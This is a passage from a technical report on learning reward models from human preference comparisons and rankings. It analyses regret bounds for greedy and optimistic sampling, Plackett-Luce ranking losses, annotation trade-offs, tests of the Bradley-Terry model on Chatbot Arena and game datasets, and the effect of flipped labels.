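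*Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) shows how to choose comparisons with an optimal regret rate, using any online method that predicts win probabilities with low squared error. That method can be a one-pass update. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, low prediction regret also implies low squared error in the win probabilities, so in principle many of the earlier algorithms could supply these predictions. The result covers a fixed number K of responses per prompt, so it suits choosing among a few candidates better than searching everything a language model could write.

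### When randomness explores for free

In RLHF, developers seldom train a language model to maximise the reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. A policy assigns a probability π(a) to each response to a prompt. With penalty strength ρ and reference policy π₀, the objective is

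average reward − ρ × KL(π, π₀)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The policy that maximises it is

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/ρ) / N

where N makes the probabilities sum to 1. Greedy sampling means putting the current estimate of the reward into this formula and drawing responses from the result, with no allowance for uncertainty.

The formula gives every response a nonzero probability if the reference policy does. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probabilities, and the reward model again scores C 1.39 below the other two. With ρ = 1, greedy sampling still draws C 11% of the time, so the mistake is soon corrected. With ρ = 0.1, it draws C about once in two million draws.

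*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this observation to prove a regret bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability of every response stays within a factor exp(1/ρ) of its reference probability. The algorithm draws one response from the greedy policy and the other from the reference policy, refits the reward model to all comparisons so far, and repeats. Its regret grows like log T, compared with √T for the bounds above.

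Most of that improvement comes from the way this theory measures regret. KL-regularised regret is the shortfall in the penalised objective, which depends on the square of the error in the rewards. For example, if two equally good responses have equal reference probabilities and ρ = 1, misjudging the gap between their rewards by 0.2 lowers the objective by 0.005, and misjudging it by 0.1 lowers it by a quarter as much. Squared errors shrink like 1/t as data accumulate, so their sum grows like log T. Without the penalty, a small error can switch the choice from the best response to a slightly worse one, and the loss can be as large as the error. Errors shrink only like 1/√t, so their sum grows like √T.

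So a logarithmic bound does not mean users see better responses. With the true rewards of A, B and C and ρ = 1, the best penalised policy shows C only 58% of the time. It has no KL-regularised regret but loses 0.42 units of true reward per round compared with always showing C. The second response, drawn from the reference policy, loses 0.67 on average, but KL-regularised regret leaves out this loss. Li and colleagues' decision regret averages over both responses, and by that measure even the best penalised policy would lose about 5,500 units in 10,000 rounds.

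### How strong the penalty has to be

The bound of Wu and colleagues contains the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new pair can still reveal disagreement among candidate rewards that agreed on all the earlier pairs. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove it. For the Bradley-Terry model and N candidate reward functions, they bound the KL-regularised regret of the same algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a constant times

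(1/ρ) exp(2/ρ) log T log(NT/δ)

The proof is short when people give rewards directly. The fitted reward is accurate on average under the policies that produced the past data. Any greedy policy's probabilities are within a factor exp(2/ρ) of those under each past policy, so the squared error under the next policy is larger by at most that factor. At round t this error is at most of order exp(2/ρ)/t, up to a logarithmic factor, and summing over rounds gives the bound.

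Because of the exponential factor, the result is useful only for strong penalties. The factor is 7.4 at ρ = 1 but 485 million at ρ = 0.1. The constants are large even at ρ = 1. With direct rewards, 1,000 candidate functions and a 5% failure probability, the explicit bound on the total loss after 30,000 rounds is about 250,000, although the loss by then can be at most 15,000. The bound drops below the largest possible loss after roughly 800,000 rounds.

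Wang and colleagues compare greedy sampling with optimism, which adds an allowance for uncertainty to each estimated reward. Their bound for greedy sampling contains exp(2/ρ) log T. The bound for optimism has the eluder dimension in its place, and it never exceeds order √T, even when the penalty is very weak. Greedy sampling therefore has the better guarantee when the penalty is strong, while optimism has the better one when it is weak.

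Their simulation used direct rewards, with three prompts, three responses, five candidate functions and 5,000 rounds. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than optimism under strong and moderate penalties, but under weak penalties it could settle on poor responses, and optimism did better. Wu and colleagues simulated comparisons among six responses with ρ = 1 and found greedy sampling slightly worse than optimism. Because the two simulations differ in their feedback and in the size of the allowance, we can't tell from them at what penalty strength the better method changes when the feedback is comparisons.

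If the penalty is too weak for greedy sampling, the learner needs optimism, and confidence sets are hard to construct for a large neural network. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) builds the optimism into the fit instead. In each round it minimises the total logistic loss minus α times the best penalised objective achievable under the candidate reward. Among rewards that explain the answers about equally well, this favours one that rates some response highly. In the opening example, three losses are weak evidence, so a large enough α would raise C's reward until the learner tried it again. The method also requires the average reward to be zero, because otherwise the fit could raise the penalised objective just by adding a constant to every reward.

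For features of norm at most 1, the method's KL-regularised regret is of order √(dT) times a factor that includes exp(2B + B/ρ). This exponential is about 20 at B = ρ = 1 and about 160,000 at ρ = 0.1, so the theoretical regret of this method also grows sharply when the penalty is weak. In simulations with ten responses, averaged over 50 runs, a well-chosen α gave slightly higher regret than plain refitting in the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run.

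### Learning only which response is best

In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) uses a weaker standard than policy accuracy. The learner still collects comparisons by greedy sampling, but regret counts only the true reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model ranks highest. Under certain conditions, the expected total regret stays bounded however long the stream runs.

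There is a minimum gap in reward between the best response and every other response. Once the errors in the estimated rewards are small compared with that gap, the top-ranked response is the best one, and reducing the errors further doesn't change which response ranks first. The probability of a larger error falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so the expected losses have a finite sum.

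The minimum gap must exist under every candidate reward function as well as under the true one. The linear rewards in most of this theory violate this condition, because if θ can be any vector of norm at most B, it can be zero, and then all the responses tie. A finite list of candidate parameters can satisfy the condition, but a developer rarely has one. Kang defends the gap as a difference large enough for users to notice, which is reasonable for the true reward but harder to justify for every other candidate.

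Lee, Hong and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove fast rates for any strongly convex penalty, not just the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for preferences that may be cyclic. Their bound for greedy sampling assumes that the data cover all the features and is of order d⁴(log T)²/ρ or d²√T, whichever is smaller. At d = 4,096, d² alone is 16.8 million.

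### Does greedy sampling need refitting?

The greedy algorithms of Wu, Wang and Kang and their colleagues refit to the whole history in every round, as does the optimistic method of Cen and colleagues. None of these papers proves that a one-pass update would perform as well.

For linear rewards, a proof seems feasible. The argument of Wang and colleagues requires the total squared error on past data to grow only logarithmically. The one-pass update's confidence set implies this, since it bounds the sum of (z_i·(θ_t − θ*))² over past comparisons by κβ². With rewards between 0 and 1, the κ for the possible gaps is only about 5. A proof would still have to extend the bound from the pairs that people compared to the average over pairs that the policy could have drawn, which is a standard kind of step. The resulting bound would grow with d and include the large constants in β.

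### Two older ways to learn from choices

The next two methods are one-pass and store no matrix. Both avoid confidence sets, one by requiring more from the user and the other by trying random changes.

Pannaga Shivaswamy and Thorsten Joachims introduced coactive learning in 2012. The learner shows the single response with the highest estimated reward, and the user gives back a better one, for example by editing the text or by clicking a result further down a list. Let z_t be the features of the improved response minus those of the response shown. The update, called the preference perceptron, is

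θ_{t+1} = θ_t + z_t

This is the gradient step with η = 1 and the surprise replaced by 1.

The response shown had the highest estimated reward, so θ_t·z_t is at most zero. Expanding ‖θ_t + z_t‖² therefore gives ‖θ_{t+1}‖² ≤ ‖θ_t‖² + 4L². Since θ starts at zero, its norm after T rounds is at most 2L√T. The true reward gained through the user's improvements is the sum of θ*·z_t, which equals θ*·θ_{T+1} and so is at most 2BL√T. If each improvement closes at least a fraction c of the gap in true reward between the response shown and the best response, the regret, which is the total reward lost by the responses shown, is at most 2BL√T/c.

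This bound contains neither d nor κ, and it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. At BL = 1, T = 30,000 and c = 0.1, it is about 3,500, compared with a maximum of 60,000, even with 4,096 features. The corresponding expression for pairs that serve a user was 2.2 million. The bound is smaller here because a person who improves a response shows the learner a better one, so the learner doesn't have to explore to find it, as it would if the person only chose between two poor responses. If some of the supposed improvements fall short, the shortfall divided by c is added to the bound.

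Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims proposed dueling bandit gradient descent in 2009 to tune search engines from clicks. Its parameter vector directly determines what the system shows, without a reward model.

1. Draw a random direction and move the current parameters a short way along it to get a candidate.
2. Show the user results from both the current parameters and the candidate.
3. If the candidate wins, move the current parameters a smaller distance in the same direction. Otherwise leave them alone.

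Candidates that improve the results win more often than those that make them worse, so on average the parameters move roughly in the direction of better results. The regret is of order T^(3/4) if the value of the results is a smooth, concave function of the parameters.

That assumption doesn't fit a system that shows the highest-scoring response from a list, because a small change in the parameters usually leaves the choice unchanged and occasionally switches it. The method also learns little from each answer when there are many parameters. With 4,096 of them, a random step typically has only 1/64 of its length along the direction of steepest ascent. A reward model avoids this problem because the feature difference z already gives the direction to move in.

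## How are rankings of three or more responses used?

To update the reward model, a developer can treat a ranking of K responses as one observation, a series of choices, or K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. All three methods extend the pairwise update and estimate the same θ, but they differ in how far one ranking moves θ and how much evidence the ranking appears to contain.

### A ranking as repeated choice

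The Plackett-Luce model assumes that a person first picks the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage, the probability of picking a response is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials for all remaining responses.

Suppose A, B and C have rewards 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these rewards are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, so the person picks A first with probability 2.718/4.086 = 0.665. The person then picks B over C with probability 1/1.368 = 0.731. The correct order therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, so more than half of all rankings contain a mistake. The completely reversed order has probability 0.024.

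A finishes above B in three of the six possible orders, and the probabilities of those orders add up to 0.731, the same probability the Bradley-Terry model gives for a reward gap of 1. The two probabilities match for any pair in a ranking of any length, so rankings and pairwise comparisons can train the same reward model.

### The loss and its gradient

Number the responses in the order in which the person ranked them, and let φ_k be the features of response k. Minus the logarithm of the ranking's probability is

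ℓ(θ) = Σ_{j=1}^{K−1} [ log Σ_{k=j}^{K} exp(φ_k·θ) − φ_j·θ ]

with one term for each stage. The last response needs no term because nothing is left to choose. The loss is 0.72 for the correct order in the example and 3.72 for the reversal.

Differentiating the logarithm of the sum gives an average of the remaining features, weighted by the current choice probabilities. If φ̄_j is that average, then

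∇ℓ(θ) = Σ_j (φ̄_j − φ_j)

At each stage, gradient descent moves θ towards the features of the chosen response and away from φ̄, the average features weighted by the model's choice probabilities. Two responses require only one stage, with φ̄ = pφ_1 + (1 − p)φ_2. If response 1 is chosen, the gradient is (p − 1)(φ_1 − φ_2), which is the pairwise gradient (p − y)z with y = 1.

The Hessian of each stage's loss is the covariance matrix of the remaining responses' features under the choice probabilities. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the loss is convex. A pairwise comparison provides curvature in only one direction, while a ranking of K responses can provide it in K − 1 directions.

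### Three ways to update

The simplest method adds up the gradients of all the stages and takes one step. Another takes a separate step for each stage and recalculates the probabilities between steps. A third splits the ranking into pairs and processes them like ordinary comparisons. Zhu and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers split rankings this way. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) try the local-norm update both per stage and per pair in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*.

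The table shows the result of each method when a person ranks the responses A, B, C, but the model wrongly scores C one unit ahead. Every response has its own weight, and η = 0.5.

| Update | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One step on the full ranking | 0.394 | 0.260 | 0.346 |
| One step per stage | 0.394 | 0.241 | 0.365 |
| One step per pair | 0.590 | 0.107 | 0.304 |

The first two methods give nearly the same results. The stage-by-stage update moves B and C slightly less because the first stage has already corrected part of the error between them. The pairwise update moves A much further because A wins two comparisons but only one stage. The difference grows with the length of the ranking. Seven responses, for example, give six stages but 21 pairs.

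### Why the pairs are not independent

If A beat B and B beat C, the ranking already implies that A beat C, but the pairwise loss counts this third pair as a new answer. In the example, treating the three pairs as independent gives a 12.7% probability to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, a 2026 paper on training robots from rankings, says that splitting a ranking into pairs keeps the data but discards the joint structure.

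The effect is easy to calculate when all K responses are equally good. A response's total surprise over its pairs is the number of responses it beat minus (K − 1)/2. If the pairs were independent, the variance of this total would be (K − 1)/4. In a random ranking, every position is equally likely, so the variance is (K² − 1)/12, which is (K + 1)/3 times as large, while the curvature is the same.

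This affects both the step size and the confidence set. With a constant step size, the long-run noise is proportional to the gradient's variance divided by the curvature. To keep the noise at the level of independent comparisons, a developer has to multiply η by 3/(K + 1), which is 0.75 for three responses and 0.375 for seven. Standard errors calculated from the pairwise curvature are too small, and the true standard errors are 1.15 times as large for three responses and 1.63 times as large for seven.

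The next table gives the number of independent comparisons that would determine the rewards equally well, again for equally good responses.

| Responses | Best one only | Full ranking | Ranking split into pairs | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 7 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 7.9 | 21 |

A ranking of seven responses contains 21 pairs but provides about as much information as nine separate comparisons. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses only about 11% of that information, and splitting a ranking of three loses 4%.

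Zhu and colleagues prove the general version of this result for refitting. With enough data, both estimators centre on the true parameter, but the full-ranking estimator has the smaller variance. For limited data, however, their bound is larger for the full ranking. Ignoring constants, it has an extra factor of K² and contains exp(4BL) where the pairwise bound contains κ, which makes it about 280 times larger at K = 7 and BL = 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute the worse dependence on K to a loose analysis, so these bounds are no reason to split rankings.

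### When people name only the best response

Sometimes a person picks one response out of several without ranking the rest. This is the first stage of a ranking, and the multinomial logit model gives its probabilities. Lee and Oh (2024), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Multinomial Logistic Bandit*, adapt the one-pass update to such choices by changing only two terms. The surprise times z becomes φ_chosen − φ̄, the features of the chosen response minus the average features under the model's choice probabilities. The slope times zzᵀ becomes the covariance matrix of the features under the same probabilities.

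The step size for K options, ½ log(K + 1) + 2, barely depends on K, rising from 2.9 for five options to 3.4 for 15. In this setting, the user can also choose nothing, which works like an extra option with a fixed reward.

Lee and Oh's learner tries to show a set from which the user will choose something. If all items are equally valuable to the learner and the "nothing" option has weight 1, the regret is of order d√(T/K), and a lower bound matches this up to logarithms. Larger sets therefore reduce regret, but mostly because the user is more likely to choose something from any large set, which doesn't help a reward model. With 15 items of reward 0, the user chooses nothing only one time in 16, so even a badly chosen set adds little regret. In line with this, Lee and Oh prove a sharper bound that depends on p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the user chooses nothing from the best set. When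 items differ in value, the guarantee is d√T and no longer improves with K.

The simulations used 100 items with five features each and ran for 3,000 rounds, with sets of five, 10 and 15 items. Regret tended to fall with larger sets when the items had equal value, but not when their values differed. The one-pass method had lower regret than two earlier methods, and its running time per round stayed constant while theirs grew.

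For learning the rewards themselves, asking a person to pick the best of several responses gives little more information than asking them to compare two. The table above shows that when the responses are equally good, one such pick is worth at most two comparisons, however many responses the person sees. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) similarly finds that in ranking a fixed list of items, larger sets don't give a faster rate of learning than pairs if people name only the winner.

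Longer lists need not enlarge the confidence set, though. The radius in the 2024 paper contains a factor of log K. In *Improved Online Confidence Bounds for Multinomial Logistic Bandits*, Lee and Oh (2025) remove this factor and obtain a radius of order √(d log t) + B√d. They also give a method based on refitting whose regret bound has no polynomial dependence on B, so here too the proven advantage of refitting is in handling large rewards.

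### A guarantee that improves with longer rankings

Earlier theory did not show a benefit from longer rankings. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) use a statistical design to choose which sets of K items people should rank, so that the rankings are as informative as possible overall. But according to Lee and colleagues, the error bound for that method grows like K³, even though a longer ranking contains more information.

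Their own algorithm, M-AUPO, receives a random prompt in each round, chooses up to K responses, and observes a full ranking. It builds the set one response at a time. In the pairwise version, the score of a set S is

(1/|S|) Σ_{pairs in S} σ′(z·θ_t) zᵀC⁻¹z

The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring pair and keeps adding the response that raises the score most, until the set has K responses or every addition would lower the score. If all the slopes σ′ were equal, the score would measure how widely the features spread around their average, and adding a response can never reduce that spread. The algorithm therefore stops before reaching K responses only when the remaining candidates would create pairs whose results the model can already predict.

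After T rankings, the algorithm deploys the response with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. If every ranking has K responses, the main term in the bound on the reward lost is of order

d/√(KT)

This term contains no exponential in B. The proof assumes linear rewards, features of norm at most 1, rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model, and prompts from a fixed distribution. The accompanying lower bound is d/(K√T), which is smaller by a factor of √K. The upper bound probably has the right dependence on K, because a ranking has K − 1 informative stages and each can provide only limited information.

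The exponential moves to a second term, which is of order exp(6B)d²/T for the pairwise version and K⁴ times larger for the stage version. This term shrinks faster than the main term but starts out far larger. With B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the pairwise version's second term falls below the main term after about 20 million rankings when d = 5 and K = 5, and after about two trillion when d = 2,048 and K = 3.

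Another problem with the theorem for pairs is its confidence radius. Lee and colleagues state a radius of the same order for both versions, with no polynomial dependence on K. This is plausible for stages, because each choice follows the model's probabilities given the earlier ones, so the fair-bet argument for comparisons still works. But the variance calculation above implies that the radius for pairs must grow like √K, and putting that radius into their proof would cancel the improvement with K. The table shows that the pairwise estimates still improve with longer rankings, so the proof needs repair rather than the method.

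The simulations used five features, 100 prompts and 100 possible responses, with results averaged over 20 runs. The loss in reward shrank as K rose from 2 to 10. With K = 5, after 200 rounds, M-AUPO's loss was 0.02 with pairs and 0.04 with stages. Choosing five responses at random gave losses of 0.07 and 0.08. Comparing the current favourite with a random response gave losses of 0.13 and 0.14, though this method received one comparison per round instead of a ranking of five.

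The pairwise version did better even though splitting rankings into pairs discards information. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how the sets are chosen, because the stage version has to compute an average over possible rankings to choose them and can only approximate it. The pairwise version skips this calculation, which also saves time even though it makes more parameter updates.

They then used 5,000 prompts from each of two public datasets, TREC-DL and NECTAR, with 2,048 features from Google's Gemma-2B. After 20,000 rounds with K = 3, M-AUPO had a rescaled loss of 0.22 on TREC-DL, compared with 0.29 for random sets. On NECTAR the figures were 0.17 and 0.21. Larger K helped on both datasets. A reward model based on Mistral-7B generated all the rankings and served as the ground truth, so the results don't measure how well people rank.

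### Is a longer ranking worth the effort?

These experiments measure the amount of data by the number of rankings, but annotators take longer to rank seven responses than to make a pairwise comparison. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the trade-off as richer information in exchange for a greater burden on annotators. According to the table, a ranking of seven saves annotation time if it takes less than 8.8 times as long as a comparison.

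Whether it does depends on how annotators spend their time. If they spend most of it reading, seven responses take 3.5 times as long as two, and an hour of ranking yields 2.5 times as much information as an hour of comparing. If they spend most of it weighing responses against each other, ranking loses its advantage. Sorting seven responses takes at least 13 comparisons in the worst case, because 12 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 4,096 of the 5,040 possible orders. The ranking provides as much information as 8.8 separate comparisons, so 13 separate comparisons would provide more. Rankings therefore suit long responses that take a while to read but are easy to judge.

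Longer lists may also cause more mistakes. Zhu and colleagues point to the limits of human memory and cite a recommendation to ask for rankings of no more than seven options. *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) includes a temperature τ in the Plackett-Luce model, which can be used to calculate the effect of extra noise. All rewards are divided by τ, so a higher temperature makes rankings more random. For nearly equal responses, the information in a ranking falls by a factor of τ². If a ranking of seven takes 3.5 times as long as a comparison, a modest loss of care is enough to remove its advantage, which disappears at τ ≈ 1.6. At that temperature, a response that is one unit better is preferred 65% of the time, compared with 73% at τ = 1.

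Mistakes in a ranking also come in groups. An annotator who misreads the worst of seven responses and puts it first reverses six pairs. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore corrects for errors in the whole ranking instead of in each pair. It guards against the ranking with the highest loss, which is the one that orders responses from the model's lowest score to its highest.

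None of these papers measures how long people take to rank AI responses or how much noisier their rankings become as K grows. A developer could find out by giving similar annotators the same responses, some as pairs and some as lists, and fitting a separate temperature to each format. If the temperatures differ, the developer should use both when training the reward model on the combined data, because with a single temperature the noisier format will make all the reward gaps look too small.

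## What happens when people do not answer as the model assumes?

The bounds on prediction regret still hold, because their proofs don't use the Bradley-Terry model. The confidence sets depend on that model, so they and every guarantee built on them can fail. The table separates three kinds of failure. The link is the curve that turns a reward gap into a win rate, and it is logistic in the Bradley-Terry model.

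| What goes wrong | Prediction regret | Ranking by fitted reward | Confidence sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No single reward explains the answers | Holds, but the best parameter may predict badly | A correct ranking may not exist | Can fail |
| The link is wrong | Holds | Can fail if some pairs rarely meet | Can fail |
| Someone flips up to C labels | Holds on the labels as recorded | Depends on C | Hold if widened to allow for C |

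The proof behind the confidence sets assumes that each answer is a fair bet at the odds implied by the true parameter θ*. Suppose the best available parameter implies a win rate of 50%, the real rate is 70%, and the proof's average over parameters predicts 60%. The gambler's money then grows by an average factor of 0.7 × (0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × (0.4/0.5) = 1.08 per round. The proof's bound on that money no longer holds, so the confidence set can shrink around a wrong parameter.

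### Answers that no single reward explains

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the three responses equal rewards. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, the same as a coin flip, while the true probabilities have a loss of 0.611. If people never compare A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

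A cycle can appear even if every person is consistent. For example, three equal groups of annotators might rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, with rewards of 2, 0 and −2 from best to worst. Each group follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the pooled annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 59% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons again rates all three equally, which matches no group's preferences.

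Evidence for real cycles among AI responses is weak. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three language models in Chatbot Arena data whose observed majorities form a cycle, violating even the weakest form of transitivity, although one model still beats every other. But three evenly matched models produce a cycle by chance a quarter of the time, and a dataset with many models contains many such triples. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured cycles in language models' judgments of long answers and found rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Noise alone could explain these rates too, since independent Bradley-Terry answers are circular 12.7% of the time in the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1.

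If cycles matter, a richer model can represent them. The bilinear preference model of Lee and colleagues scores a pair of responses by φᵀMφ′, where φ and φ′ are their features and M is a skew-symmetric matrix. Swapping the responses therefore reverses the sign of the score. With two features, three responses spaced evenly around a circle and a suitable M, each response beats the next with probability 70%. The score is linear in M, so online gradient descent and its regret bound still apply with the logistic link, but M has about 8.4 million free entries when d = 4,096. Lee and colleagues also analyse a method that explores first and then commits to one policy. If M has rank 2r, the regret is of order the smaller of √(rT/ρ) and r^(1/3)T^(2/3), where ρ is the penalty strength. This bound has no polynomial factor of d, but it assumes that the data cover all the features.

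### A wrong link

The exact shape of the link matters little for moderate gaps. TrueSkill, a rating system for games, uses the Gaussian distribution function instead of the logistic one. If the logistic function's input is multiplied by 1.7, the two curves never differ by more than one percentage point. The relative difference is larger for rare upsets. At a gap of 3 on the Gaussian scale, the weaker side wins 0.13% of the time under the Gaussian link and 0.6% under the rescaled logistic one.

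Data processing can distort the link more. If a dataset records only the majority vote of three annotators, a gap of 1 produces a recorded win rate of 82% instead of 73%, which looks like a gap of 1.5, and a gap of 2 looks like 3.2. Careless answers make gaps look smaller. If annotators give the wrong answer 10% of the time at random, a gap of 1 looks like 0.8 and a gap of 5 looks like 2.1. In both cases the better response still wins more than half of its comparisons, but no set of rewards reproduces all the win rates exactly.

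### Testing the model on real comparisons

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets. Seven contain results from chess, Go, Scrabble, tennis, Renju, StarCraft and Hearthstone, and the eighth is the Chatbot Arena dataset mentioned earlier, with about 1.5 million battles. They split each dataset at random into two halves and fitted ratings to the first half. They then fitted new ratings to the second half twice, once without and once with the two players' first-half ratings as added terms. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the added terms should improve the fit only by chance.

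The test rejected the model on six datasets but not on Chatbot Arena or Hearthstone. Tang and colleagues then replaced the added terms for those two with ones that can represent cycles, and the test rejected the model on both. The p-values were 0.001 for Chatbot Arena, below 0.0001 for tennis and Hearthstone, and below 10⁻¹⁰ for the other five datasets.

The paper doesn't discuss a problem with the test on the first six datasets. The new ratings can take any value, so they can already account for any multiple of the difference between the two first-half ratings. The added terms can therefore contribute only a multiple of the sum of those ratings, which favours whichever player is listed first. But Tang and colleagues had randomised the listing order to remove any first-move advantage, so the sum shouldn't improve the fit either, even if the Bradley-Terry model is badly wrong. A fully converged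 fit should give a test statistic of around 1, yet the reported values run from 37 to 193,411. The optimiser may have stopped before it found the best new ratings, which is more likely with thousands of players.

The cyclic terms don't have this problem, so the rejections for Chatbot Arena and Hearthstone are more convincing. Tang and colleagues also ran a test that adds each player's current Elo rating, which fixed ratings can't account for because it changes from game to game. With η = 0.08, this test rejected a fixed Bradley-Terry model on all eight datasets, but with η = 0.01 it did not reject the model on Renju or StarCraft. The test can detect changes in skill as well as a wrong model.

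For Chatbot Arena, the departure from the model's assumptions looks real but tiny. The test half has about 750,000 battles, so a p-value of 0.001 corresponds to the cyclic terms reducing the loss by only about 0.00001 per battle.

### Why does Elo predict well anyway?

Tang and colleagues compared Elo with two richer systems. Elo2k gives each player two vectors, which have four numbers each in this comparison, and can represent cycles. The pairwise method estimates a separate win rate for each pair of players, starting from an imaginary record of five wins each. The next table shows the average prediction losses. The values in the last column are not in the paper. They were calculated for this report from each dataset's size, using Tang and colleagues' bound on Elo's average regret.

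| Dataset | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Pairwise | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 39 | 0.571 | 0.583 | 0.675 | 4.8 |
| Renju | 50 | 0.604 | 0.611 | 0.669 | 4.3 |
| Tennis | 53 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.682 | 4.1 |
| Go | 60 | 0.644 | 0.637 | – | 3.9 |
| Chess | 125 | 0.639 | 0.639 | – | 2.7 |
| Scrabble | 201 | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.689 | 2.1 |
| Hearthstone | 4,626 | 0.690 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.44 |
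| Chatbot Arena | 23,157 | 0.661 | 0.661 | 0.662 | 0.20 |

Elo does as well as Elo2k or better on most of the datasets. It does worse on Go, where TrueSkill beats both with a loss of 0.632. TrueSkill also gives each player a single skill rating, but it tracks the rating's uncertainty. Hearthstone is the only dataset where a richer system beats every single-rating system.

Tang and colleagues explain this through regret. A richer model can fit better in hindsight but has more to learn, which can raise its regret. Elo is online gradient descent, so the earlier regret guarantee applies whether or not its model is right.

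The guarantee is too weak to explain the results. Tang and colleagues assume that ratings stay between −5 and 5, which gives an average regret of at most about 21√(N/T) for N players and T games. For tennis this bound is 4.1, well above the loss of 0.693 from always predicting 50%. For Chatbot Arena it is 0.20, which is informative but still six times Elo's improvement over always predicting 50%.

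With more realistic inputs, the regret argument works for Chatbot Arena but not for the other datasets. If the best ratings have a root-mean-square size of 1, or 174 chess points, and the average squared surprise is 0.22, the earlier regret formula with the best constant step size gives a bound of about 0.66√(N/T). For Chatbot Arena this is 0.006, well below Elo's improvement of 0.032 over a coin flip. The bound exceeds the improvement on every other dataset, including tennis, where the bound is 0.13 and the improvement is 0.07.

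The bound also doesn't explain why Elo beats Elo2k. Elo2k has a non-convex loss and no comparable guarantee, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't imply high regret. Simulations provide better evidence. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from win rates that were transitive but didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. With 1,000 players, Elo predicted better than the richer systems. With 100 players, each playing ten times as many games, the richer systems could overtake it. When skills changed and players met opponents of similar rank, Elo still did reasonably well while Elo2k became much worse. Sparsity had the same effect in real data. Elo2k had a lower loss than Elo on games of chess variants among 2,862 frequent players, with about 8,200 games each.

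Reward models are usually trained on sparse data. For example, 30,000 comparisons and 4,096 features give about seven comparisons per weight, fewer than the 19 games per rating in StarCraft, the sparsest of the eight datasets. With so few comparisons per weight, a model that can represent cycles would probably predict worse than one that cannot, unless the cycles are strong or the model has few extra parameters.

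### How uneven matchmaking can reverse a ranking

Tang and colleagues prove that if all pairs are equally likely to meet, the fitted ratings eventually rank players by their average win rate. This order is correct if a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent, which is true for any increasing link function.

They then give an example with five players, numbered from strongest to weakest, in which only four pairs meet:

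| Pair | Win rate of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 99% |
| 2 against 4 | 70% |
| 3 against 5 | 99% |
| 4 against 5 | 51% |

Player 2 would beat player 3 60% of the time, but they never meet. The fitted ratings for players 1 to 5 are 5.48, 0.89, 4.60, 0.04 and 0, so player 3 ranks far above player 2 and has a predicted 98% chance of beating player 2. The logistic link causes the error. Player 3 nearly always beats player 5, and player 5 is about as good as player 4, so the model predicts that player 3 would nearly always beat player 4, although the true figure is 60%.

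The model fits all four observed win rates exactly, so more data of this kind would never reveal the mistake. Uncertainty estimates don't reveal it either. After 10,000 simulated games, resampling gave 90% intervals of 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3.

The example is extreme, but uneven matchmaking is common. In seven of the eight real datasets, stronger players tended to meet stronger opponents. On Chatbot Arena, the correlation between opponents' ratings was 0.37.

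### What one flipped label does

A flipped label changes y by 1, so before any projection it shifts the updated parameter by exactly ηz from where the correct label would have put it, whatever the model predicted. This shift has norm at most 2Lη and changes the compared pair's reward gap by η‖z‖². In Elo with K = 32, a flipped result leaves the rightful winner 32 points lower than the correct result would have, and the rightful loser 32 points higher.

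The displacement doesn't grow afterwards if η‖z‖² is at most 8 and the later pairs and answers stay the same, because each later step then preserves or shrinks the distance between the parameter with the flip and the one without it. C flips can therefore move the final parameter by at most 2LηC. If the choice of pairs depends on the reward model, one flip can change which comparisons follow, so this bound no longer applies.

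Prediction regret also rises slowly with the number of flipped answers. A flip changes the loss at θ by z·θ, so each flip adds at most 4BL to the usual bound on regret measured on the correct answers. At BL = 1 and T = 10,000, 150 flips double the earlier bound from 600 to 1,200.

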